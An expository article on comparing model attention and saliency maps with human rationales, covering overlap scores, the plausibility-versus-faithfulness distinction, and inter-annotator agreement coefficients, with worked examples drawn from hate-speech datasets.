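# How disagreement among human annotators limits what can be learned by comparing a model's reasoning with human judgment

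## What is measured when model attention is compared with human judgment

A machine-learning model that classifies texts or images gives an answer without a reason, and it can give the right answer based on the wrong evidence. In one common check, annotators mark the words or the part of a picture that justify the answer, a separate calculation estimates which parts the model relied on, and a score shows how much the two overlap. Researchers then treat the score as an oversight signal, a measurement people use to judge whether a model is working as it should. However, annotators who agree on the answer often mark different evidence for it. How much this disagreement matters depends on what the score measures.

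In an invented example, a classifier labels the post "Those people are vermin and the town should drive them out" as hateful. Its attention map, which scores each word by how much the model relied on it, gives the highest scores to *vermin*, *people* and *town*, in that order. Two annotators also call the post hateful. Anna marks *those people are vermin* because she thinks the insult is enough to make it hateful. Ben marks *vermin* and *drive them out* because he reads the post as a call to expel someone. Neither has misread the post. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a hateful post on which three annotators marked different words.

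### Human marks and model maps

Anna's four words are her rationale, meaning the words a person or a model marks as the reason for a label. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three crowd workers label each of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab as hateful, offensive or normal. They collected rationales by asking two or three workers to highlight the words behind every hateful or offensive label. The posts averaged about 23 words, and workers highlighted between five and six.

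For images, the counterpart is a region annotation, in which a person outlines or points to the part of a picture that they consider the evidence for a finding. Researchers often reuse boxes that annotators drew to locate an object, although marking where an object is differs slightly from marking what shows that it is there. For written reasoning, people mark individual steps as sound or faulty.

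In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer computes a new representation of each word as a weighted average over the words of the text. The weights in this average are called attention weights, and a large weight seems to indicate that a word is important. A transformer has many layers, each with several sets of weights called heads, so researchers must choose which weights to compare with human judgment.

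Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, show how much hangs on that decision. They trained classifiers on news sentences in which trained annotators had marked the words that made a sentence biased, and then derived a map from each classifier in three ways:

- last-layer attention: the final layer's weights from the token that the classifier uses to make its decision;
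- attention rollout: the heads averaged within each layer, mixed half and half with the identity matrix to allow for information that bypasses attention, and multiplied across layers;
- gradient times attention: each last-layer weight multiplied by how strongly the output would respond to a change in it.

Each attention map's score is the probability that it ranks a word the experts marked above one they did not, so 0.5 is chance. For one model, RoBERTa-base, last-layer attention scored 0.492, rollout 0.426 and gradient times attention 0.687. The model and the experts were the same in all three cases, so the score depends on the method used to produce the map as well as on the model.

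Other methods don't use attention. *Grad-CAM* (2016) is widely used for images. A convolutional network turns a picture into a stack of small grids, each showing where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the score for one class, such as "dog", responds to changes in each grid in the last convolutional layer, then sums the grids, weighted by those responses. This gives a coarse map of the regions that support "dog". LIME, which works on both text and images, repeatedly deletes parts of the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to the results, whose coefficients serve as the map. Researchers can also ask a language model to name its evidence, or read its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer.

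### The scores

The simplest scores treat both sides as sets of words or pixels. Call the model's set M and the reference H, the reference being the human annotation, single or combined, against which a model is scored. Intersection over union (IoU) divides what the sets share by everything they cover between them, and F1 divides twice the shared part by the sum of their sizes:

IoU = |M ∩ H| / |M ∪ H|

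F1 = 2 |M ∩ H| / (|M| + |H|)

The map's top three words and Anna's four have two in common, *people* and *vermin*, and include five distinct words in total, so IoU is 2/5 and F1 is 4/7.

| Compared sets | Shared words | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map and Anna | 2 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Map and Ben | 1 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Anna and Ben | 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The model's attention map agrees with each annotator better than the annotators agree with each other. Its intersection over union (IoU) of 0.40 is low on a scale that runs to 1, but well above the 0.14 that a second human achieves. This is why researchers are interested in the noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect model could expect against an imperfect reference.

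For a single pair of sets, the two scores carry the same information, since F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU). A threshold removes this equivalence. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven text datasets with human rationales, counts a predicted rationale as a match only if its IoU with a human one exceeds 0.5, and then computes an F1 over the matches. Two rationales of five words each must share at least four words to match. The map above matches neither Anna's rationale nor Ben's, so it scores zero, although Anna marked two of its three words.

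The choice of score can change which model appears to resemble people more. Mathew and colleagues applied both scores to attention maps from BERT, an early transformer, and from a smaller recurrent network. BERT did better on word-level F1 (0.497 versus 0.369), but the recurrent network did better on the thresholded score (0.167 versus 0.130).

The result also depends on how many words are kept from the attention map, which gives each word a number. Mathew and colleagues kept the top five, the average length of a human rationale in their data. In the invented case, keeping a fourth word, *are*, would have raised the IoU with Anna from 0.40 to 0.60 and made the post a match.

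The area under the precision-recall curve avoids choosing a cut by using every possible one. Precision and recall are calculated after each word in the map's ranking. Precision is the share of words so far that the annotator marked, and recall is the share of the annotator's marked words that have appeared so far. Against Anna, precision is 1 and recall 0.25 after *vermin*, 1 and 0.5 after *people*, and 0.67 and 0.5 after *town*. The values for all eleven words form a curve, and the area under it is the score. A random ordering of a long text scores roughly the share of words that people marked. That share is about 0.23 in HateXplain and 0.06 in the news sentences that Chen and colleagues used, so the same score is further above chance in the news sentences.

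If the human judgments are also graded, for instance by the share of annotators who marked each pixel, rank correlation can compare the human and model orderings. It replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. When there are no ties, the usual formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pixels and d is the difference between a pixel's two ranks. The result ranges from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. Every pixel counts equally, including the many to which both the annotators and the model gave little weight.

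Hit rate comes from the Pointing Game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) and uses only the map's highest-scoring point. The point is a hit if it falls on the annotated object and a miss if it does not, and the rate is hits divided by hits plus misses. A variant described in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) divides the total score inside the object's box by the total score of the whole map, so a map scores lower when more of its total falls outside the box. In the invented case, both annotators marked the top word, *vermin*, so the map scores a hit against each of them and the hit rate does not show their disagreement.

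IoU has a different limitation, because it combines two kinds of mismatch in one score, leaving out what people marked and adding what they did not. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) separates them with two measures. Ground Truth Coverage, which corresponds to recall, is the share of the human set that the map includes, |M ∩ H| / |H|. Saliency Coverage, which corresponds to precision, is the share of the map's set that lies inside the human set, |M ∩ H| / |M|. The two values are 0.50 and 0.67 for Anna, and 0.25 and 0.33 for Ben.

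These measures, combined with whether the prediction was correct, sort cases into eight patterns. A correct answer with high Saliency Coverage and low Ground Truth Coverage is a "sufficient subset", as when the classifier identified a tractor from its tire. A correct answer with the opposite scores is "context dependent", as when the saliency map covered a streetcar and its tracks. A wrong answer with low IoU is a "distractor". In one picture labeled "moped", the map covered a church in the background and the classifier answered "church".

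Boggust and colleagues spent half an hour reviewing a melanoma classifier with a dermatologist, comparing LIME maps with lesion outlines that stood for human judgment. Some maps extended past the outline into the surrounding skin. The dermatologist found these interesting rather than alarming because cancerous cells can lie beyond the pigmented border, so the low Saliency Coverage may have reflected a limit of the outline. Enough other maps fell on peripheral skin or on artifacts in the photograph that the dermatologist concluded, "I would discard the model." That conclusion depends on whether the LIME maps represent the model correctly, which Boggust and colleagues call "an orthogonal issue" to their own work. It may be orthogonal to sorting images, but someone deciding whether to use a classifier on patients needs to know whether the maps represent it correctly.

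### Plausibility and faithfulness

All the scores above measure plausibility, the standard term for how closely an explanation resembles one a person would give. They do not measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to evaluate the two separately, though they defined plausibility slightly differently, as how convincing the explanation is to humans.

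They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human reference answers cannot settle the question either, since they express what a model *should* do, and an explanation method also has to work on wrong predictions. To show that explanations can be useful without being faithful, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though every highlight misdescribed the model. Their worst case is a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility for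 its own sake as an ethical problem.

According to *QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020), many works that proposed explanation methods relied on plausibility to judge faithfulness, often without acknowledging it.

Tests of faithfulness change the input and measure how the model's output changes. DeYoung and colleagues adopted two, both based on the probability the model gives its original prediction. Comprehensiveness is the drop in that probability when the rationale is deleted; a large drop means that the words mattered to the prediction. Sufficiency is the drop when everything else is deleted; a small drop means that the rationale was enough. Neither measure uses Anna's or Ben's judgments. If the classifier gives "hateful" a probability of 0.90 on the full post, 0.35 without *vermin*, *people* and *town*, and 0.80 on those three words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency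 is 0.10.

Attention weights can become more similar to human rationales without becoming much more faithful to how a model reaches its predictions. Mathew and colleagues trained their recurrent network a second time, adding a penalty when its attention weights differed from the human rationales. The area under the precision-recall curve for its attention map rose from 0.643 to 0.841, but comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed, only went from 0.278 to 0.281. They also mapped the same networks with LIME, which estimates each word's importance from how the output changes when words are deleted. For those maps, the area rose only from 0.650 to 0.685. The training made the attention weights more like the human rationales but changed the evidence behind the predictions much less.

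Chen and colleagues found a similar result by intervening on the model's internal activity. They blanked out the words that experts had marked, restored the activity of a few attention heads, and measured how much of the original prediction came back. Across eight model configurations, they saw no consistent relation between this recovery and agreement with the experts. Eight is a small number, and the test also depends on human judgment, since the experts' marks determined which words to blank out.

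Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether attention weights are faithful explanations at all. As *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) recounts, Jain and Wallace found that altering the weights often barely changed a classifier's prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this does not rule out an explanatory role. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) argues against reading raw weights as causal explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) borrows a test for saliency methods from Adebayo and colleagues, which scrambles the model's weights and checks whether the explanation changes. An explanation that does not change explains nothing about the model, although it might still outline a dog in an image and score well against a human-drawn box.

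Researchers also disagree about whether models' written explanations of their own answers are faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions this because a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate access to how it reached that answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations helped other models predict the explaining model's behavior in every case tested, and that for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Neither claim concerns whether the explanations resemble human ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measured both faithfulness and resemblance to human judgment by asking models for edits that would change their own decisions. Larger models gave more faithful edits, and their edits fell more often on words that humans had marked. But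 adding rationales to the prompt made the edits more human-like and less faithful.

Faithfulness is hard to measure. The available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes their validation as an open problem. Tests that delete words leave broken sentences, on which a model may behave oddly. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested four small transformers on six datasets and found that sufficiency mostly reflects how the surrounding words interfere with the rationale, not how informative the rationale is in itself.

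Rychener and colleagues tried to avoid relying on annotators' judgment by choosing a task where, unlike in hate speech detection, the task itself determines which sentence is the evidence. Their model decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question, so the sentence with the answer must be the decisive one, and IoU against that sentence no longer depends on anyone's opinion.

### Human rationales under the faithfulness tests

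If human rationales are the standard for a good explanation, they should score well on the faithfulness tests. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, checked this on six datasets with four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four. They rescaled the scores on both tests to run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

The human rationales often scored poorly. Their comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was between 0.3 and 0.5, meaning that the model kept much of its confidence without any of the text people had marked. In five of the six datasets, the rationales were also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests.

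A low sufficiency score can result from an annotator's omission or from a gap in what the model has learned. In one example, the task was to check a claim about the release year of Puff Daddy's album *No Way Out*. The text gave the title and the year, 1997, but sufficiency fell to 0.005 because the annotator had not marked the title. In another, the text said a man "sits" on a couch and the claim had him "laying down". The annotator marked exactly those words, but sufficiency was 0.002 because the model had not learned that the two are incompatible. When a Wikipedia comment contained no personal attack, annotators rightly marked nothing. In one such example, the empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency because the model predicted "no attack" even for a blank input.

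Carton and colleagues corrected for that last effect by measuring each score against what the model does with no text. They also trained RoBERTa on only the marked words. In four of the six datasets, a model that saw only rationales at test time, with or without such training, was more accurate than one that saw full texts. So in many cases people had marked useful evidence that the standard tests rated poorly. The models are now old and small, and the exact figures probably do not carry over. Regardless of the figures, a rationale can be good evidence for the label but a poor description of what a given model used, so a perfectly faithful map can score low against it.

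### From overlap to a verdict

Spelled out, the inference from a high score to a trustworthy model runs as follows.

1. People know which evidence justifies the answer.
2. Their marks record that evidence.
3. The attention map records what the model used.
4. So where marks and map overlap, the model reasoned soundly.

People may not know the right evidence. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. That research concerns people's knowledge of their own motives, and an annotator could misunderstand those while still seeing what counts for or against a label. But the labels are sometimes doubtful too. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain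 posts where a classifier had disagreed with the human label, and judged 335 of them problematic. Because they reviewed only disagreements, this is not an error rate for the whole dataset, but it does mean that some rationales justify a label that a careful reader would reject.

Highlights can also fail to show what annotators know. Mathew and colleagues could not always get the person who had labeled a post to highlight it, so some highlights explain a label that someone else chose. In one of the datasets that DeYoung and colleagues assembled, annotators compared two sentences, but the instructions let them highlight words in only one if they judged the pair neutral. Many annotators also stop once they have marked enough to support the label, so a model loses points for relying on evidence they skipped.

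A map is faithful if it records what the model used, and human marking cannot establish that. Even a correct map describes only one input. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) took a sentence in which the word "memorable" had a high score and tested the natural generalization that more positive words would score at least as high, which held 3.1 percent of the time.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion goes too far, because a set of words doesn't show how the model combined them. A classifier that reacts to *vermin* in any sentence would also highlight it in a complaint about rats. Low overlap is inconclusive too, because a model may have learned something effective but counterintuitive. To catch such models, *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends running the Pointing Game alongside a test of what the classifier responds to.

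Comparing an attention map with human judgment assumes that the map shows which words the classifier used, that annotators mark the evidence correctly, and that they mark all of it. Disagreement between annotators affects whether the last two assumptions hold. When two annotators mark different words, either one of them is wrong about the evidence, or both are right and each has marked only part of it. Whether the map is faithful to the classifier is a separate problem. Agreement between the annotators would not show which words the classifier used, and a perfectly faithful map would still have to be scored against one annotator's marks or the other's.

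## How annotators differ and how their agreement is measured

Annotators highlight different words for different kinds of reasons. They may select a word by accident, tend to highlight more or less than others do, or interpret the same post differently. Suppose five more annotators read the invented post "Those people are vermin and the town should drive them out", for which Anna's rationale was *those people are vermin*.

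| Kind of difference | What the other annotator does | Word-level F1 with Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Means to mark Anna's words but releases the mouse early, leaving *those people are* | 0.86 |
| Boundary | Marks *people are vermin*, without *those* | 0.86 |
| Amount | Marks the whole post | 0.53 |
| Different but sufficient evidence | Marks *drive them out* | 0 |
| Different label | Marks Anna's four words, but as the reason for "offensive" rather than "hateful" | 1 |

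The slip omits the insult itself and the boundary difference omits only the word *those*, yet both score 0.86. The annotator who disagrees with Anna about the label scores 1. The one who marks *drive them out* scores 0, although a call to expel people is a good reason to label the post hateful.

Real annotators differ in these ways too. *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure* (Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier, 2015) gives the example of "Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)", where three annotators find the same company, but one marks the whole name and the other two mark separate parts that don't touch. Annotators also differ in how much they mark. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski, 2016) cites an analysis of a well-known photograph collection in which the number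 of segments people drew in the same image could vary by a factor of ten.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) sort the causes of disagreement into data, task and annotator. A short post may lack context, the instructions may be vague, and annotators may be careless or hold different values. One study they cite found that moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. The causes also interact. Anna marked *vermin* and Ben marked *drive them out*, but they might have marked the same seven words if the instructions had asked for every word that supports the label.

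### Error, bias and plurality

When human marks are used as a reference, it matters whether a difference would shrink if more people annotated the text. Independent errors, which one annotator makes regardless of what the others do, tend to average out because most people will mark a word that one person missed by accident. A shared bias leads annotators to make the same mistake, so more annotators of the same kind only repeat it. Legitimate plurality means that more than one way of marking the text is correct. Extra annotators then give a better estimate of how common each way is, but they don't bring the marks closer together.

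Shared bias is hard to notice because it produces agreement. Artstein and Poesio (2008) write in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". James (2026) writes in *Counting on Consensus* that a uniform group of experts can have this problem, and so can annotators on a tight deadline, whose superficial judgments may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Instructions can also raise agreement for the wrong reasons, for example by letting people highlight only one of two sentences.

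An individual annotator's tendency is harder to classify. Someone who always highlights whole sentences will disagree with others predictably. Lampert and colleagues would call this bias, as opposed to variance between annotators or within one annotator over time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses statistics to separate such predictable disagreement from random noise. In its case study, some pairs of annotators consistently agreed or diverged, and the paper concludes that such patterns make a single shared truth harder to defend.

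The pattern is evidence against random noise. It is weaker evidence that every reading is legitimate, since two people who misunderstood the instructions in the same way would also agree with each other and diverge from everyone else. Separating a misunderstanding from a valid reading requires looking at the annotators' reasons. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error if the annotator chose it for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or a misread instruction. It reports that annotators disagreed on over 30 percent of examples in two datasets of preferences between language-model answers, and that pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. People can reasonably prefer different answers, so error may well account for a larger share of disagreement in a task such as outlining a fracture.

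### Agreement on labels and words

Inter-annotator agreement is how closely different people's annotations of the same items match. For example, two people might each mark 10 words in a 100-word text, with six of those words in common.

| | Second person marks | Second person does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| First person marks | 6 | 4 |
| First person does not mark | 4 | 86 |

Raw agreement, written Ao for "observed", is the share of words on which they made the same decision:

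Ao = (6 + 86) / 100 = 0.92

Most of this agreement comes from the 86 words that neither person marked. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives a more extreme example, a task in which about 200 of 19,000 words belong to the phenomenon of interest. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would still have a raw agreement of 98 percent.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating Ae, the agreement to expect if each person had marked words at random at their own usual rate:

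κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Each person in the example marks a tenth of the words. By chance, both would mark a given word with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. So Ae is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. For the same marks, F1 is 12/20 = 0.60 and IoU is 6/14 = 0.43.

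Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula but works for any number of annotators. Let c be the number of annotators, and n(i,k) the number who gave item i the label k. Agreement on an item is the share of annotator pairs who chose the same label, and observed agreement is the average over all items:

Agreement on item i = Σₖ n(i,k) (n(i,k) − 1) / (c (c − 1))

If two of three annotators mark a word, one of the three pairs agrees, so the word contributes 1/3. Chance agreement is Ae = Σₖ pₖ², where pₖ is label k's share of all annotators' judgments combined.

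Fleiss' kappa pools all annotators' judgments when it estimates chance agreement, so it is not simply an extension of Cohen's kappa, despite the shared name. The two give different results when annotators mark different amounts. If one person marks 20 of 100 words and another marks only five of those 20, Cohen's kappa is 0.35 and Fleiss' is 0.31. Cohen's is higher because it includes the gap between their marking rates in the chance level, so the gap lowers the score less. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when the purpose is to learn whether other annotators would reproduce the data, but say the difference is usually small and shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

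Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average distance between two judgments of the same item, and De is the average distance between any two judgments in the whole dataset, whichever items they belong to. With I items, N judgments in total, nₖ judgments with label k, and a distance d(k,l) between labels k and l, the formulas for complete data are:

Do = Σᵢ Σₖ Σₗ n(i,k) n(i,l) d(k,l) / (I c (c − 1))

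De = Σₖ Σₗ nₖ nₗ d(k,l) / (N (N − 1))

If every pair of different labels has distance 1, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. In the 100-word example, alpha is 0.558 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.556. James equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when there are two annotators and no missing data, but Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows that alpha pools the judgments as Fleiss' kappa does.

Alpha can handle missing annotations, and researchers can choose the distances between labels, so that confusing "hateful" with "offensive" counts half as much as confusing "hateful" with "normal". They can also treat each whole rationale as one label and use lack of overlap as the distance. But the result depends on which overlap measure they pick. The distance between Anna and Ben is 0.86 if it is 1 − IoU and 0.75 if it is 1 − F1, and Artstein and Poesio warn that different distances give different alphas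 for the same annotations.

### Why kappa approaches F1

Now put the same marks in texts of different lengths, with 10 words per person and six shared each time.

| Words in the text | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.992 | 0.596 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Only the number of unmarked words changes. F1 and IoU ignore those words and stay where they are, while kappa climbs toward F1. Artstein and Poesio give a formula that explains why, for two people who mark equally many words. Let δ be the share of words that both mark, and ε the share that the first person marks and the second does not:

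κ = δ / (δ + ε) − ε / (1 − δ − ε)

The first fraction is F1. In the 100-word text, the formula gives 0.06/0.10 − 0.04/0.90, or 0.60 − 0.044. In the 1,000-word text, the second fraction falls to 0.004/0.99, or about 0.004.

The result also holds when people mark different amounts. Write a for the words both marked, b and c for the words only one of them marked, and d for the words neither marked. Then:

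κ = 2(ad − bc) / ((a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d))

As d grows, the terms without d in kappa's formula become negligible, d cancels, and kappa approaches 2a / (2a + b + c), which is F1. Hripcsak and Rothschild pointed this out in 2005, and Evans (2025) demonstrates it numerically in *F-measure*. With a = 227, b = 31 and c = 50, F1 is 0.849. Kappa is 0.675 when d is 192, and it approaches 0.849 as Evans raises d to almost 40,000.

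Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, give the condition for this as chance agreement of zero. Only chance agreement on the marked words approaches zero, falling from 0.01 in the 100-word text to 0.0001 in the 1,000-word text. Total chance agreement rises from 0.82 to 0.98, because two people who mark very few words will leave nearly all the same words unmarked by chance.

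When annotators highlight phrases, d may have no definite value. A highlight could start and stop almost anywhere, so nobody can count the phrases that both annotators left unmarked. F1 avoids this problem because it doesn't use d, but it also doesn't correct for chance. Two people who each marked a random 23 percent of the words, roughly the density of the HateXplain rationales, would have an F1 of about 0.23 with each other. Kappa and F1 can therefore differ widely on short posts, and a researcher who compares a kappa between humans with an F1 between a model and a human may mistake a difference in formulas for a difference in agreement.

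Critics often complain that kappa can be low when raw agreement is high. If 95 percent of items belong to one category, two people labeling at random in those proportions agree 90.5 percent of the time, so a raw agreement of 90 percent is worse than chance. Artstein and Poesio defend this behavior, arguing that reliability in such data depends on whether people agree on the rare category. Mathet and colleagues, following Krippendorff, give the example of 5,000 patients of whom five are ill, where doctors who cannot agree on those five are unreliable even if they agree on the other 4,995.

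James lists Gwet's AC1 as a more stable alternative to kappa for unbalanced data. With two categories, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that annotators mark. AC1 is a poor choice for sparse rationales, because Artstein's two annotators with no marked words in common would get an AC1 of about 0.98, compared with a kappa of about −0.01.

### Spans and regions

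All these calculations treat a highlight as a series of separate decisions about words. Mathet and colleagues list several problems with this. Two adjacent phrases look the same as one long phrase, and moving a boundary by one word is penalized as much as missing a one-word phrase completely. A stricter method counts a phrase as a match only if both annotators chose the same boundaries. *Those people are vermin* and *people are vermin* would then be a complete mismatch, despite a word-level F1 of 0.86.

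Krippendorff developed a unitizing alpha for tasks in which people decide for themselves where the units begin and end. It squares the length of every stretch on which two annotators conflict and compares the total with the total expected by chance, so one conflict of ten words counts twice as much as two conflicts of five. In an example that Mathet and colleagues take from Krippendorff, two observers mark and label units along a line of length 76 and conflict over stretches of 10, 5, 8, 5 and 5. The squares add up to 239. The pair of observers is counted in both directions, so observed disagreement is 2 × 239 / (76 × 2) = 3.145. Sliding the units past one another through every possible position gives an expected disagreement of 5.286, so alpha is 1 − 3.145/5.286 = 0.405.

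Mathet and colleagues' own measure, gamma, first works out which phrase of one annotator corresponds to which phrase of the other. When position is all that matters, the cost of pairing two phrases is:

((difference between starts + difference between ends) / (sum of lengths))²

An unpaired phrase carries a penalty of 1. The method searches for the set of pairings with the lowest total penalty, then divides that total by the average number of phrases per annotator. Anna's phrase runs from position 0 to 4, and *people are vermin* runs from 1 to 4, so pairing them carries a penalty of (1/7)², or 0.02. When Anna is compared with Ben, the lowest total comes from pairing her phrase with *vermin*, for a penalty of 0.36, and leaving *drive them out* unpaired, for a penalty of 1. Dividing 1.36 by the average of 1.5 phrases gives 0.91.

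Gamma is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. To estimate the latter, the program cuts an annotated text at random points and swaps the pieces, or lines up annotations from different texts. Gamma treats a loose boundary as a much smaller disagreement than a missing phrase, which suits rationales better than word-by-word kappa does. It still counts Ben's extra phrase as a disagreement even if Ben and Anna are both right.

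Researchers usually measure agreement on image regions with Dice, which is F1 computed over pixels instead of words. Lampert and colleagues compared each pair of annotators with F1 because it excludes pixels that neither annotator marked. Cropping an image's empty background therefore doesn't change Dice, but it lowers raw agreement and kappa.

The same shift between two outlines lowers Dice more for small regions than for large ones. If two people outline the same square, 10 pixels wide, and one outline sits two pixels to the side, Dice is 0.80. For a square 50 pixels wide with the same shift, it is 0.96. Dice is also zero whenever two regions don't overlap, whether they are a few pixels apart or on opposite sides of the image.

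### What the coefficients leave out

In the 100-word example, eight words were marked by only one annotator. Those marks could come from mistakes, loosely drawn boundaries or a second good reason for the label, and kappa would be 0.56 in every case.

Disagreement puts a lower limit on error, but only if there is just one correct way to mark the text. Lampert and colleagues use a bound from the statistician Padhraic Smyth, under which at least as many annotators must be wrong about each item as are in the minority. On each of the eight disputed words, one of the two people is wrong, so at least eight of their 200 judgments, or 4 percent, are errors. There is no upper limit, because both people could be wrong about any of the other 92 words.

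A single coefficient can also hide large differences within a dataset. Artstein describes a study in which four annotators rated how coherent a computer character's replies were. Alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 for direct answers, but only 0.097 for evasive ones. The annotators generally rated evasive replies as less coherent than direct ones, which kept the overall figure high, but they barely agreed on which evasive replies were more coherent than others. Agreement on rationales could look good for a similar reason if many posts contained an obvious slur.

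Researchers often translate coefficients into words. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 is "moderate", which covers the 0.56 in the example. Computational linguists have mostly followed a stricter convention from Krippendorff, in which values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions, so 0.56 would be too low even for those. Krippendorff later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". These bands are conventions, and nobody derived them from how much a given amount of disagreement damages a later comparison with a model. F1 and gamma have no standard bands. James recommends confidence intervals, which at least show how far a coefficient might move with a different sample.

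Every coefficient also assumes that the annotators worked independently. Many projects add adjudication, in which annotators discuss their differences or another person settles them. If the two people in the example discuss their eight disputed words and settle on a joint rationale, they will agree perfectly, but only because the procedure required it. Artstein and Poesio consider data from such discussions unusable for measuring whether others would reproduce the annotations. They also worry that long-term collaborators may agree because they know the research's purpose rather than because they followed the written instructions.

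Adjudication can still improve a reference by catching slips, and it should catch many of them, since an annotator who sees a word they missed can add it. It is much less likely to catch a shared bias, because the discussion starts with the points on which annotators differ. Where several markings are legitimate, adjudication replaces them with one, and the choice may depend on who argued better or had more seniority. Studies should therefore report the agreement before discussion, whether the annotators were highlighting words or judging steps in a model's written reasoning. Keeping the original marks lets others see what the discussion removed.

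### Agreement with oneself

Annotators do not always agree with their own earlier judgments. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that people gave inconsistent responses about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. Some of the disagreement between two annotators must therefore come from each person's own inconsistency.

A simulation by Richie and colleagues shows how large this part could be. They created two artificial annotators with identical standards. For each item, both had the same probability of giving a positive label, but each drew the label separately, as if one person had labeled everything twice. Their average kappa was about 0.16 and their average F1 was 0.58. Richie and colleagues acknowledge that most practitioners would find this agreement unrealistically low. In a second experiment, they made the annotators more consistent and gave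 them different thresholds for a positive label. Even so, the first experiment shows that low agreement between two people does not prove that they hold different standards.

Researchers can test whether momentary lapses explain disagreement between annotators by having the same people annotate some texts again. If Anna's new marks match her old ones with an F1 of 0.90 but match Ben's with only 0.25, lapses probably don't explain their disagreement. If her new marks match her old ones with an F1 of only 0.30, researchers can learn little from her low agreement with Ben about how either of them reads the post.

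Artstein notes that annotators who repeat a task might remember their earlier annotations, which would make them look more consistent than they are. A longer gap reduces that risk but gives them time to change their minds. Annotators who misunderstood the instructions may also repeat the same mistake, so high self-agreement can help rule out carelessness but cannot show that their annotations are correct.

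## Disagreement over which words justify a label

Two people who call a post hateful usually share some of the words in their rationales and differ on the rest. This overlap varies widely between datasets. Muscato and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha for two hate speech datasets, HateXplain and HateBRXplain. The latter contains 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians.

| | HateXplain | HateBRXplain |
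|---|---|---|
| Annotators per text | three crowd workers | two experts |
| Possible labels | hateful, offensive, normal | offensive, not offensive |
| Alpha for labels | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Alpha for rationales | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| IoU between annotators' rationales | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The paper prints the Brazilian dataset's name beside both IoU values, but 0.35 is evidently the value for HateXplain. Only the Brazilian labels reach Krippendorff's threshold of 0.67 for tentative conclusions. The two datasets differ in language, platform, number of labels and the annotators' expertise, so these figures cannot show why the experts agreed more.

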